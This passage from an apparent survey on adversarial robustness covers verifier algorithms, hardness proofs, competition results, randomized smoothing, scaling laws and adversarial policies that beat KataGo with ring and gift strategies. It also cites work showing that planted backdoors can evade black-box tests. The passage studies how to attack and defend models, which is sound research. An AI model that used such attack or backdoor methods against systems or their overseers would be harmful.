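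## Can the robustness of a finished network be proved?

Lange and colleagues' algorithm builds a classifier in a way that guarantees robustness. Most developers instead start with an adversarially trained network, which has no such guarantee. Testing the network with attacks cannot prove that it is robust either, so the developer needs certificates, each of which covers one picture and one perturbation budget.

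### Bounds, relaxations and case splits

A network's margin on a picture is the score of the class it outputs minus the highest score of any other class. The answer stays the same as long as the margin is positive. A verifier, a program that looks for certificates, therefore has to show that the smallest margin within the budget is positive.

Take a network with one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin

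y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This equals 1.5 − |x|, so it never falls below 0.5 and the network is robust. A verifier can find a bound with the least computation by passing the range of each value through the network. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, which gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, too low to prove robustness. The bound is loose because it assumes both ReLUs can output 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

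One remedy is to split on the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most 1, so y ≥ 0.5. If x is negative, the same argument holds with the two ReLUs swapped, which completes the proof of the property.

A linear relaxation proves it without splitting. When the input z of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

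ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y ≥ 0.5. Unlike the ranges, the lines depend on x, and their x terms cancel in the sum.

Relaxation can fail too. Consider, over the same range of x,

y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x)

The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so y is at least 0.1. At x = −0.5 both ReLUs are zero, but the line above the second is at 0.25, so the relaxation gives only y ≥ −0.15. Splitting on the sign of x again fixes this. For negative x the second ReLU is zero and y ≥ 0.1, and for positive x both units are on and y = 0.6.

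Modern verifiers combine these ideas in a method called branch and bound:

1. Compute a range for the input of every ReLU. If the range does not include zero, the unit is always on or always off within the budget, and the verifier can treat it as linear.
2. Use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, this case is finished.
3. Otherwise, run an attack. If it finds a failure, the network is not robust on this picture and the search stops.
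4. If neither succeeds, choose an undecided unit, make one case in which it is on and another in which it is off, and repeat the procedure for each.

With m undecided units, there are up to 2^m cases, or about 10^30 for m = 100. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming can find the smallest margin exactly for an ℓ∞ budget. Branch and bound therefore always reaches the right answer, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic.

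Better relaxations reduce the number of splits, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found a limit to this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Many fast verifiers relax each ReLU separately, and none of these can beat the bound from the tightest such relaxation. Salman and colleagues computed that bound for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. It closed little of the gap between what the fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. In the second example above, −0.15 is the best bound of this kind. A tighter bound requires splitting into cases or reasoning about several units together.

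### Why exact proof is hard in the worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. They proved this by encoding a logical formula as a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and it is hard to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all.

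Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact encoding. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not C" becomes 1 minus the input for C. For a clause whose three terms have the values a, b and c, four ReLUs compute

⅔ · [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c − 1)/3)

If every input is 0 or 1, each clause adds ⅓ to the network's total when at least one of its terms is true and 0 when none is. Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot raise the maximum total, because rounding them never lowers the total. With 100 clauses, the total can reach 33.3 if some assignment satisfies them all, and otherwise it is at most 33. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total stays at or below 33 would therefore also solve the logical problem quickly.

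Anyone can confirm an attacker's success by running the network on the input that makes it fail, but a defender must prove that no such input exists, which is co-NP-complete. If every robust network had a short proof of its robustness that was quick to check, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most theorists doubt.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows this for the smallest change that fools a network, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate it to within a factor of 0.99 ln k for a network with k units. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9.

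### Few inputs, random weights and uncertain weights

Three results from 2025 and 2026 examine whether milder conditions make exact verification easier.

One such condition is a small number of inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. With two inputs, that boundary is a line, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units therefore has at most 5,051 cases to check, out of 2^100 conceivable combinations of on and off units. In general, a network with n inputs and h hidden layers of w units has at most about w^(hn) linear regions, and a verifier can check them one by one.

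*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this enumeration is essentially the best possible in the worst case. For a fixed depth, the running time must grow like w to a power proportional to n, so doubling the number of inputs roughly squares the running time. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that logical problems like the one above need exponential time. Depth alone can also make verification NP-hard, even with a single input value, because each layer can fold the line of inputs in two, and fifty such folds create about 10^15 linear pieces.

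Soltanalian asked whether hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights. If they did, adding a little noise to the weights might make them easy. A similar analysis helps explain why the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Blurring a network with random noise is not enough to make exact verification easy. Soltanalian starts from formulas with m clauses in which either all the clauses can hold at once or at most 90% can. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The largest output of the network built from the formula is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them is at least m/60 ≈ 0.017m away from both. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias moves the output by at most about 0.009m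 on average. For 100 clauses, the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most four in a million. An exact verifier that was fast on average under this noise, whatever the original network, would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

The theorem concerns networks designed to be hard, with noise added afterward. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

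Verification becomes harder still if the weights themselves are uncertain, for example because radiation may corrupt a chip's memory. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studied verification that covers every combination of weights within given ranges. A unit then multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown value, so the conditions are no longer linear. The problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. This is true even if the ranges are very narrow and the network has no ReLUs, although such a network is easy to verify when its weights are fixed.

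### Why many networks can still be verified

A hardness theorem guarantees that every exact verifier is slow on some networks, but not that it is slow on most networks or on the ones developers care about. If the ranges in the first step of branch and bound settle every unit, the network is linear within the budget. The verifier can then immediately compute the smallest margin under an ℓ∞ attack, which is the margin on the original picture minus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The ranges are more likely to settle every unit when the budget is smaller or when training keeps units away from zero.

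A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its robustness is to prove. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks whose first layers map every input within the perturbation budget to the same point. The later layers therefore receive a constant input, however large they are. Four of the five verifiers proved all five such test cases, taking about four to six seconds on average, and the fifth verifier did not support the design.

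For harder cases, Troxell and colleagues measured possible sources of difficulty, including the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of the range bounds, the share of undecided units and the number of input directions that affect the margin. The main obstacle varied between test sets. On 90 checks of fully connected MNIST networks, the most successful verifier finished 47, each within six minutes. For 16 of these checks, the looseness of the range bounds was at least 200,000 times the sampled margin. In another set with larger networks, the margins in some of the hardest checks depended on more than 1,000 input directions at once. All the verifiers ran on ordinary processors, which put those designed for graphics processors at a disadvantage.

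Some networks have a structure that makes exact verification easy. If a network uses powers of its values in place of ReLUs, its decision boundary is the solution set of a polynomial equation. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, certify such a network by computing the distance from an input to this boundary. They find every candidate for the closest boundary point, including complex solutions that correspond to no real input, and keep the closest real one. The number of candidates measures how hard the problem is.

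The simplest network in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with two spheres is a polynomial network. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid in 500 dimensions, and finding the boundary point nearest to an input means solving a single polynomial equation with at most 1,000 solutions. A general bound that ignores the ellipsoid's structure would allow 2^501 solutions. But for most polynomial networks, the number of candidates for the nearest point grows quickly with network size, and Alexandr and colleagues describe the same trade-off between exact and fast answers found in ReLU verification.

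The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has been the standard test for exact verifiers since Katz and colleagues used it in 2017. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. With so few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving each of the five ranges gives 32 smaller boxes, whereas halving each of the 3,072 ranges for a CIFAR-10 image would give 2^3,072.

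Each check took Katz and colleagues from seconds to days, and some never finished. Verifiers have since become much faster, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition used ten properties and 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in the other 47.

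### What the competition's verifiers can prove

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020, most recently in Lisbon, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In 2025, seven verifiers ran on cloud computers of equal cost, and the time limits for any one set of checks could add up to no more than six hours. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its results on six of the sets show how performance varies:

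| Task | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per check | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
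| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | up to 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN left a slightly larger share of checks undecided for the vision transformers than for the CIFAR-100 networks, even though the transformers have far fewer parameters. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, including products of values that all depend on the input. The perturbation budget for the transformers was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and they classified only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

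α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the 2,699 checks in the competition's main track. That figure depends heavily on which tasks were selected, because 1,080 of the checks concern small sentence classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 units. The picture sets are instead biased toward harder checks, because their proposers had removed pictures that a basic method could already certify. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary test picture.

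The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 checks on it, but in some of them the attacker could change only a single pixel, and the size of the permitted region can affect a check's difficulty more than the size of the network does.

### When the verifier is wrong

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that issues it. In the 2025 competition, the verifier NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 checks as robust, while α,β-CROWN reported violations in 29. These add up to 219, so at least 19 checks received contradictory answers. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

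Another entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling. Its developer describes its "robust" answers as high-confidence but unsound. It answered "robust" for 795 of the 1,080 sentence checks, but α,β-CROWN found violations in 647 of the 1,080, so at least 362 of SobolBox's "robust" answers must conflict with a reported violation. Each input has only 30 values, so sampling can miss failures even in a fairly small space.

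Some of the disagreements come from rounding. In theory, a network's values are exact real numbers, but computers round them. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore published a second set of scores that accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth. This raised the number of incorrect or unsupported answers from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, but left it at zero for α,β-CROWN.

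Usually nobody knows the correct answer to a difficult check. When no verifier finds a violation, the competition counts the network as robust, which assumes that the verifiers have no shared flaw. One set of 50 checks avoids this problem by hiding a violation in each. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of them as robust, and CORA 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, but its developers designed the test.

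In May 2026, Troxell and colleagues tested verifiers on 225 networks that they had mathematically proved to be robust. Several verifiers reported violations that did not exist, often when the budget was 99.9% of the largest one the network could withstand. In separate tests, a popular verifier made the more dangerous error of certifying some networks known not to be robust, because it mishandled properties that contain "or". Its developers have since corrected the bug.

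Verifiers can reduce this dependence by outputting a proof that a much simpler program can check. Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. These proofs can be very long because they may have to record every case the verifier split.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz bound

A faster certificate uses only the margin on the original picture and a limit on how quickly that margin can change. If the margin is M and its Lipschitz constant is at most L, a change of length r to the picture lowers the margin by at most Lr, so the network's answer stays the same for every change shorter than M/L.

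A good value for L is hard to find. A simple upper bound is the product of the most that each layer's weights can stretch a change, since ReLU never stretches one. For the first example, 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the margin at x = 0 is 1.5 and the true Lipschitz constant is 1, so the safe distance is 1.5. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches lengths by √2, and the second layer's weights can stretch them by up to √2 again. The product is 2, so the certificate covers only a distance of 0.75 and cannot prove robustness over the whole range from −1 to 1.

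The bound can get much looser with depth. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, multiplying their constants gives a bound of 1,024, even if no single change is doubled by all ten. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating it to within any constant factor is also NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers.

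Developers can avoid much of this loss by choosing layers to suit the certificate. If no layer enlarges a change in its input, L is at most 1 for each score and at most 2 for the difference between two scores, however many layers the network has. Troxell and colleagues included 50 networks with a similar design, in which every layer after the first few shrinks changes, and all five verifiers certified every one. The constraint can reduce accuracy, as Bastounis and colleagues warned.

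### Certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a certificate without analysing the network's internal structure. They wrap the network in a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. If the network gives that label to a share p of noisy copies, where p is more than half, no change shorter than

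R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each value, and Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof first identifies the arrangement of the network's labels that would let an attacker do the most damage. As in the geometric theorems for Gaussian data, this is a single flat boundary between the labels. If 99% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", a flat boundary must lie 2.33σ from the picture. Moving the picture a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers the share of "cat" labels to Φ(2.33 − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches 2.33σ. Under any other arrangement of labels with the same 99% agreement, the share falls no faster.

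With σ = 0.5 and 99% agreement, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 in the ℓ2 norm, more than twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it can work with networks far too large for branch and bound. Cohen and colleagues used it with a standard 50-layer network to certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

Random tests alone barely limited the worst case, but they are more useful here because the smoothed classifier's answer is determined by an average over random noise, and that average cannot change abruptly when the picture changes slightly. The developer still has to estimate p from a finite sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. For 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99%, about 690 noisy copies must all receive the same label. Doubling the certified radius at the same noise level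 would take about 4.2 million copies.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same agreement, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. For a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, the same as a typical picture. The underlying network must classify these noisy copies correctly, so developers usually train it on noisy pictures, and accuracy falls as σ rises. Each answer also requires many runs of the network. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network can remain as fragile as before.

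### Why smoothing is weak against ℓ∞ attacks

A change of ε to each of n values has an ℓ2 length of ε√n, so a certificate for an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ change of only R/√n. The radius of 1.16 shrinks as follows:

| Picture | n | Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 1.16 | 5.4/255 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 1.16 | 0.8/255 |

Certifying the usual 8/255 with 99% agreement would require a σ of about 0.75 for the smaller picture and 5.2 for the larger one. Pixel values only range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so noise of 5.2 would hide the picture.

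Three papers from 2020 proved that replacing Gaussian noise, which suits the ℓ2 norm, with another kind of noise cannot remove the factor of √n for ℓ∞. One, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, covers a wide range of noise that is independent for each value in the input. Another, *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, by Blum, Dick and colleagues, covers any noise that protects every possible underlying network.

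For independent noise, the reason is the same cancellation that makes attacks on linear scores effective. If the underlying network adds up all n input values, an attacker can shift the sum by nε, but the noise shifts it by only about σ√n. The noise can therefore mask the attack only if σ is at least about ε√n.

A defender could try to hide this shift by adding the same random amount to every value, but the attacker can then use a different pattern of +ε and −ε. For n = 3,072, there are 3,072 mutually perpendicular patterns of this kind, each with a length of ε√n. To hide them all, the noise needs a variance of about nε² in each direction. Variances in perpendicular directions add up to the total variance, which must therefore be about n · nε². Averaged over the n values, this is nε² each, or a standard deviation of about ε√n. Correlated noise therefore does no better than independent noise,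 apart from constant factors.

Greg Yang, Duan and colleagues reached the same limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* for any certificate that uses only how often the network gives each label to noisy copies of an input. Many networks could produce the same frequencies, including one on which the attack succeeds, so the certificate has to allow for the worst of them.

The three proofs limit what this kind of evidence can establish, so a particular smoothed classifier may withstand much larger ℓ∞ changes than smoothing can prove. The proofs don't apply to branch and bound or to a Lipschitz constant measured directly in the ℓ∞ norm, because both use the network's weights. First averaging a large picture down to 32×32 removes the dependence on resolution but loses some detail.

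### What a certificate leaves out

Every certificate described here guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. A network that calls every picture a cat would receive a certificate for each of them at any budget. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that are labeled correctly and have a certificate. This share does not guarantee anything about a new photograph, which needs its own certificate and has no known correct label.

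A certificate also covers only its stated threat model. It gives no protection if the attacker rotates the picture, exceeds the budget or alters the weights stored in memory. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient black-box tests cannot rule out deliberately planted weaknesses in a network. Such checks are not easy even with access to the weights. Wurm studied the problem of finding a single pattern, drawn from a fixed set of values, that triggers a failure on all the inputs in question. In the worst case, this problem is harder than certifying one picture, and no polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks can replace the search unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

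Verifiers can handle changes other than small shifts in pixel values if those changes can be described mathematically. One set of checks in the 2025 competition concerned a robot's camera moving or turning slightly while viewing an object. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 checks, proving robustness in 94. The permitted movements were only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

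## How far have trained systems come, and does scale close the gap?

The published figures for the most robust image classifiers come from attacks, not certificates, but the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 includes one network with a certificate. That network provably withstands every permitted change on 32.24% of test images, and attacks lower its robust accuracy only to 32.64%, so the two bounds are close. However, it correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images.

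Networks without a proof of robustness score much higher. On the same ranking, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The best entry reached 59.5% in 2019, 65.9% in 2020, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. The top score rose by about 22 points in the first three years after Mądry and colleagues' network and by about 8 in the next four. As of April 2026, the newest entries were from 2024. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%.

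The network in first place comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bunzel's comparison has a different leader, the network of Amini and colleagues at 75.28%, because it uses the AutoAttack column. Their method, *MeanSparse* (2024), takes a finished robust network and inserts an operator that suppresses small variations in its internal values around their mean. An attack that replaces the operator's gradient with a substitute, as Athalye and colleagues did with rounding, brings the figure down to 73.10%. The same thing happened to two other networks with this operator:

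| Network it modifies | Robust accuracy without the operator | With it, AutoAttack | With it, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| The 2023 leader, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| The current leader, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappears, and the modified network ends up slightly below the original.

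### Measuring what scale can buy

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has stayed between 70% and 80% because networks and training sets have been too small. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, and supplemented CIFAR-10's training images with up to 100 million generated ones. By varying the image generator and how long it ran for each image, they produced seven data sets of different quality. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The data sets' FID scores ranged from 35.5 to 1.65.

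Each run used TRADES with a ten-step attack on every picture, which makes a training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. For perfect synthetic data, it is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The constant 0.48 is what remains when both are unlimited. Imperfect data raise this constant by a factor of (1 + FID)^0.16 and also change the second term. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss to robust accuracy:

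robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many pictures. Computation is proportional to N × D, so each halving of the distance to the limit takes about 370 times as much.

The formula was useful at ordinary scales, where it indicated that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for an earlier network of 267 million parameters trained with the same amount of computation. Their largest run trained 366 million parameters on 500 million pictures, counting repeats, and reached the 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The formula gives about 73% for a run of that size, after subtracting a point because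 AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used to fit it.

With N and D unlimited and perfect data, the loss is 0.48 and the robust accuracy is 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close enough to this plateau to match people would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. By the formula, that means roughly 3 trillion parameters and 45 trillion pictures. With the best generator they had, the plateau is only about 84%, and reaching 80% would take several thousand times the computation of their record run.

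The plateau is an extrapolation and is much less certain than the formula's predictions for runs of similar size. A second formula that fits the data about equally well has a constant of 0.52, which lowers the plateau to 87%. The conversion from loss to accuracy comes from networks with accuracy far below 90%. All the networks also share one design and one training method, so the limit applies to that design and method. A better method could have a different constant, and no theorem rules that out. RobustBench has no later entry that would test the forecast.

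*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines how much adversarial training language models of different sizes need to reach a fixed level of robustness. The models are trained to recognise spam, and the target is to cut the success rate of a gradient-guided attack on the text to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. The number of training examples needed falls with model size N as N^−0.42, so a model ten times larger needs about 62% fewer. But larger models use more computation per example. If that computation is proportional to N, the model ten times larger needs nearly four times as much in total. Models trained against a weaker attack, which tries random tokens, never reached the target at any size.

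### What people see in the attacked pictures

A plateau below 100% could be caused by the networks or by the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions, with no tight time limit, and then the originals. They labelled about 64% of the attacked versions correctly. If people would get the other 7,371 pictures right, as the network did, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

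Some of the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, label the pictures. They counted a picture as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four labellers were correct at any level of confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. Some of these no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had added features of another animal or object.

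The ranking uses the corrupted-instance definition of robustness, which goes by the original label. This makes sense only if no change within the budget alters the true class, but an attack at 8/255 apparently alters or erases it for about 7% of the test pictures. A network with 100% robust accuracy would have to call a picture a horse even when people confidently see a dog, which is a mistake under the error-region definition. Perfect robustness to a fixed norm ball is therefore the wrong goal wherever the ball contains pictures of another class.

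The gap of 54 steps that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes does not prevent this, because it separates only existing photographs. An attacker can make a new picture that looks like a dog without coming close to any known photograph of one. The finding also weakens the argument that human vision proves the labels stable at this budget. That argument rested mostly on attacks against ordinary networks, but Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and others in which attacks on networks that had been made robust fooled people more easily. If robust networks rely on features that people also use, an attacker has to change those features, and the share of invalid pictures may grow as networks improve.

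Invalid pictures explain only part of the gap. They account for 727 of the network's 2,629 failures. On the remaining 9,273 test pictures, the network scores 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%, which leaves a gap of 17 points.

The close match between the human score and the predicted plateau is also weaker evidence than it looks. The participants also missed more than a tenth of the original pictures, so 3 or 4 of their 9.5 missing points were not caused by the attack. There were only three participants, all from the research team. The attack also targeted the network rather than the participants, so attacking a different network would have produced different pictures and probably a different human score.

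Attacks during training can create invalid pictures as well. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training picture of a horse that could pass for a dog after the ten-step attack. Adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "horse". They suggest removing such pictures from training, but they had only preliminary results on how common these pictures are.

### A game with exact rules

In the board game Go, the rules determine who won, so the label is never in dispute, and an attacker can only make legal moves. As in every finite game of this kind, a perfect strategy exists in principle, and it would be both the strongest possible and impossible to exploit. So a failure in Go can't be due to the absence of a robust strategy or a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The difficulty is finding such a strategy in a game with about 10^172 possible states.

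KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a learned network with explicit search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and its play is already superhuman at 64 visits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search.

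The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all of its 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

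Human amateurs easily beat this adversary, although it beats a program that no professional can. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People had used KataGo for years, apparently without anyone discovering this strategy.

### Three attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from the ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as before, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits.

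Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence at a later stage, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The second defence alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the updated KataGo. The table shows win rates before and after these two defences, and the attacker's training computation as a share of the victim's.

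| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Early passing | No search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| Original | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14% |
| Original | Ring | 10 million | 72% | 14% |
| Trained on ring positions | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
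| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. Ring attacks also still worked after the first defence. After KataGo's developer added the latest attacks to its training, another adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

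For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer suspected that such a network evaluates the safety of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at about the level of the best humans, but a retrained ring adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be responsible, because a program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

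After nine rounds of defence, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against, and new attacks at high visit counts took more computation than before. But it did not learn the general idea. It had to learn each variety of attack separately, even though the rings in them look much the same to people and are about equally easy for people to defend against. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the repairs. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo require too much computation to exploit, and the later experiments do not rule this out.

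KataGo's average play at Go is far beyond any human's, the game has no ambiguous cases, and KataGo checks its moves by search. Even with all three advantages, there were positions in which a weak opponent could reliably beat it.

### More computation at answer time

Search lets a system use more computation on each answer without retraining the network. In Go it helps, but slowly. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to 10 million, about 2,400 times as much, reduced the ring adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%, though the second figure comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer. More search had a far larger measured effect after the nine rounds of training, when going from 512 visits to 4,096 cut the new adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. Part of that drop reflects the attacker's limited training compute, since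 training against a victim that searches more takes more compute. The adversary from the nine rounds, which was trained with more compute, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

Language models can use extra computation by writing a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tests whether this protects models that also read images, using 200 attacked photographs from earlier experiments by Zaremba and colleagues on the same question. It compares a reasoning model at several reasoning lengths, with and without some adversarial training of the part that reads the image. The results support the paper's hypothesis that extra reasoning mainly helps models that already have some robustness. This is probably because the model reasons from the output of the image-reading part. If an attack makes that output represent a cat as a dog, longer reasoning does little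 to correct the error.

The test is mild because the attacks on the 200 photographs were computed against other networks and did not target the model under test or its reasoning. In Go, the adversary trained directly against the program it had to beat, which is a harder test and more relevant to claims about the worst case.

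## Which limits carry over to language models?

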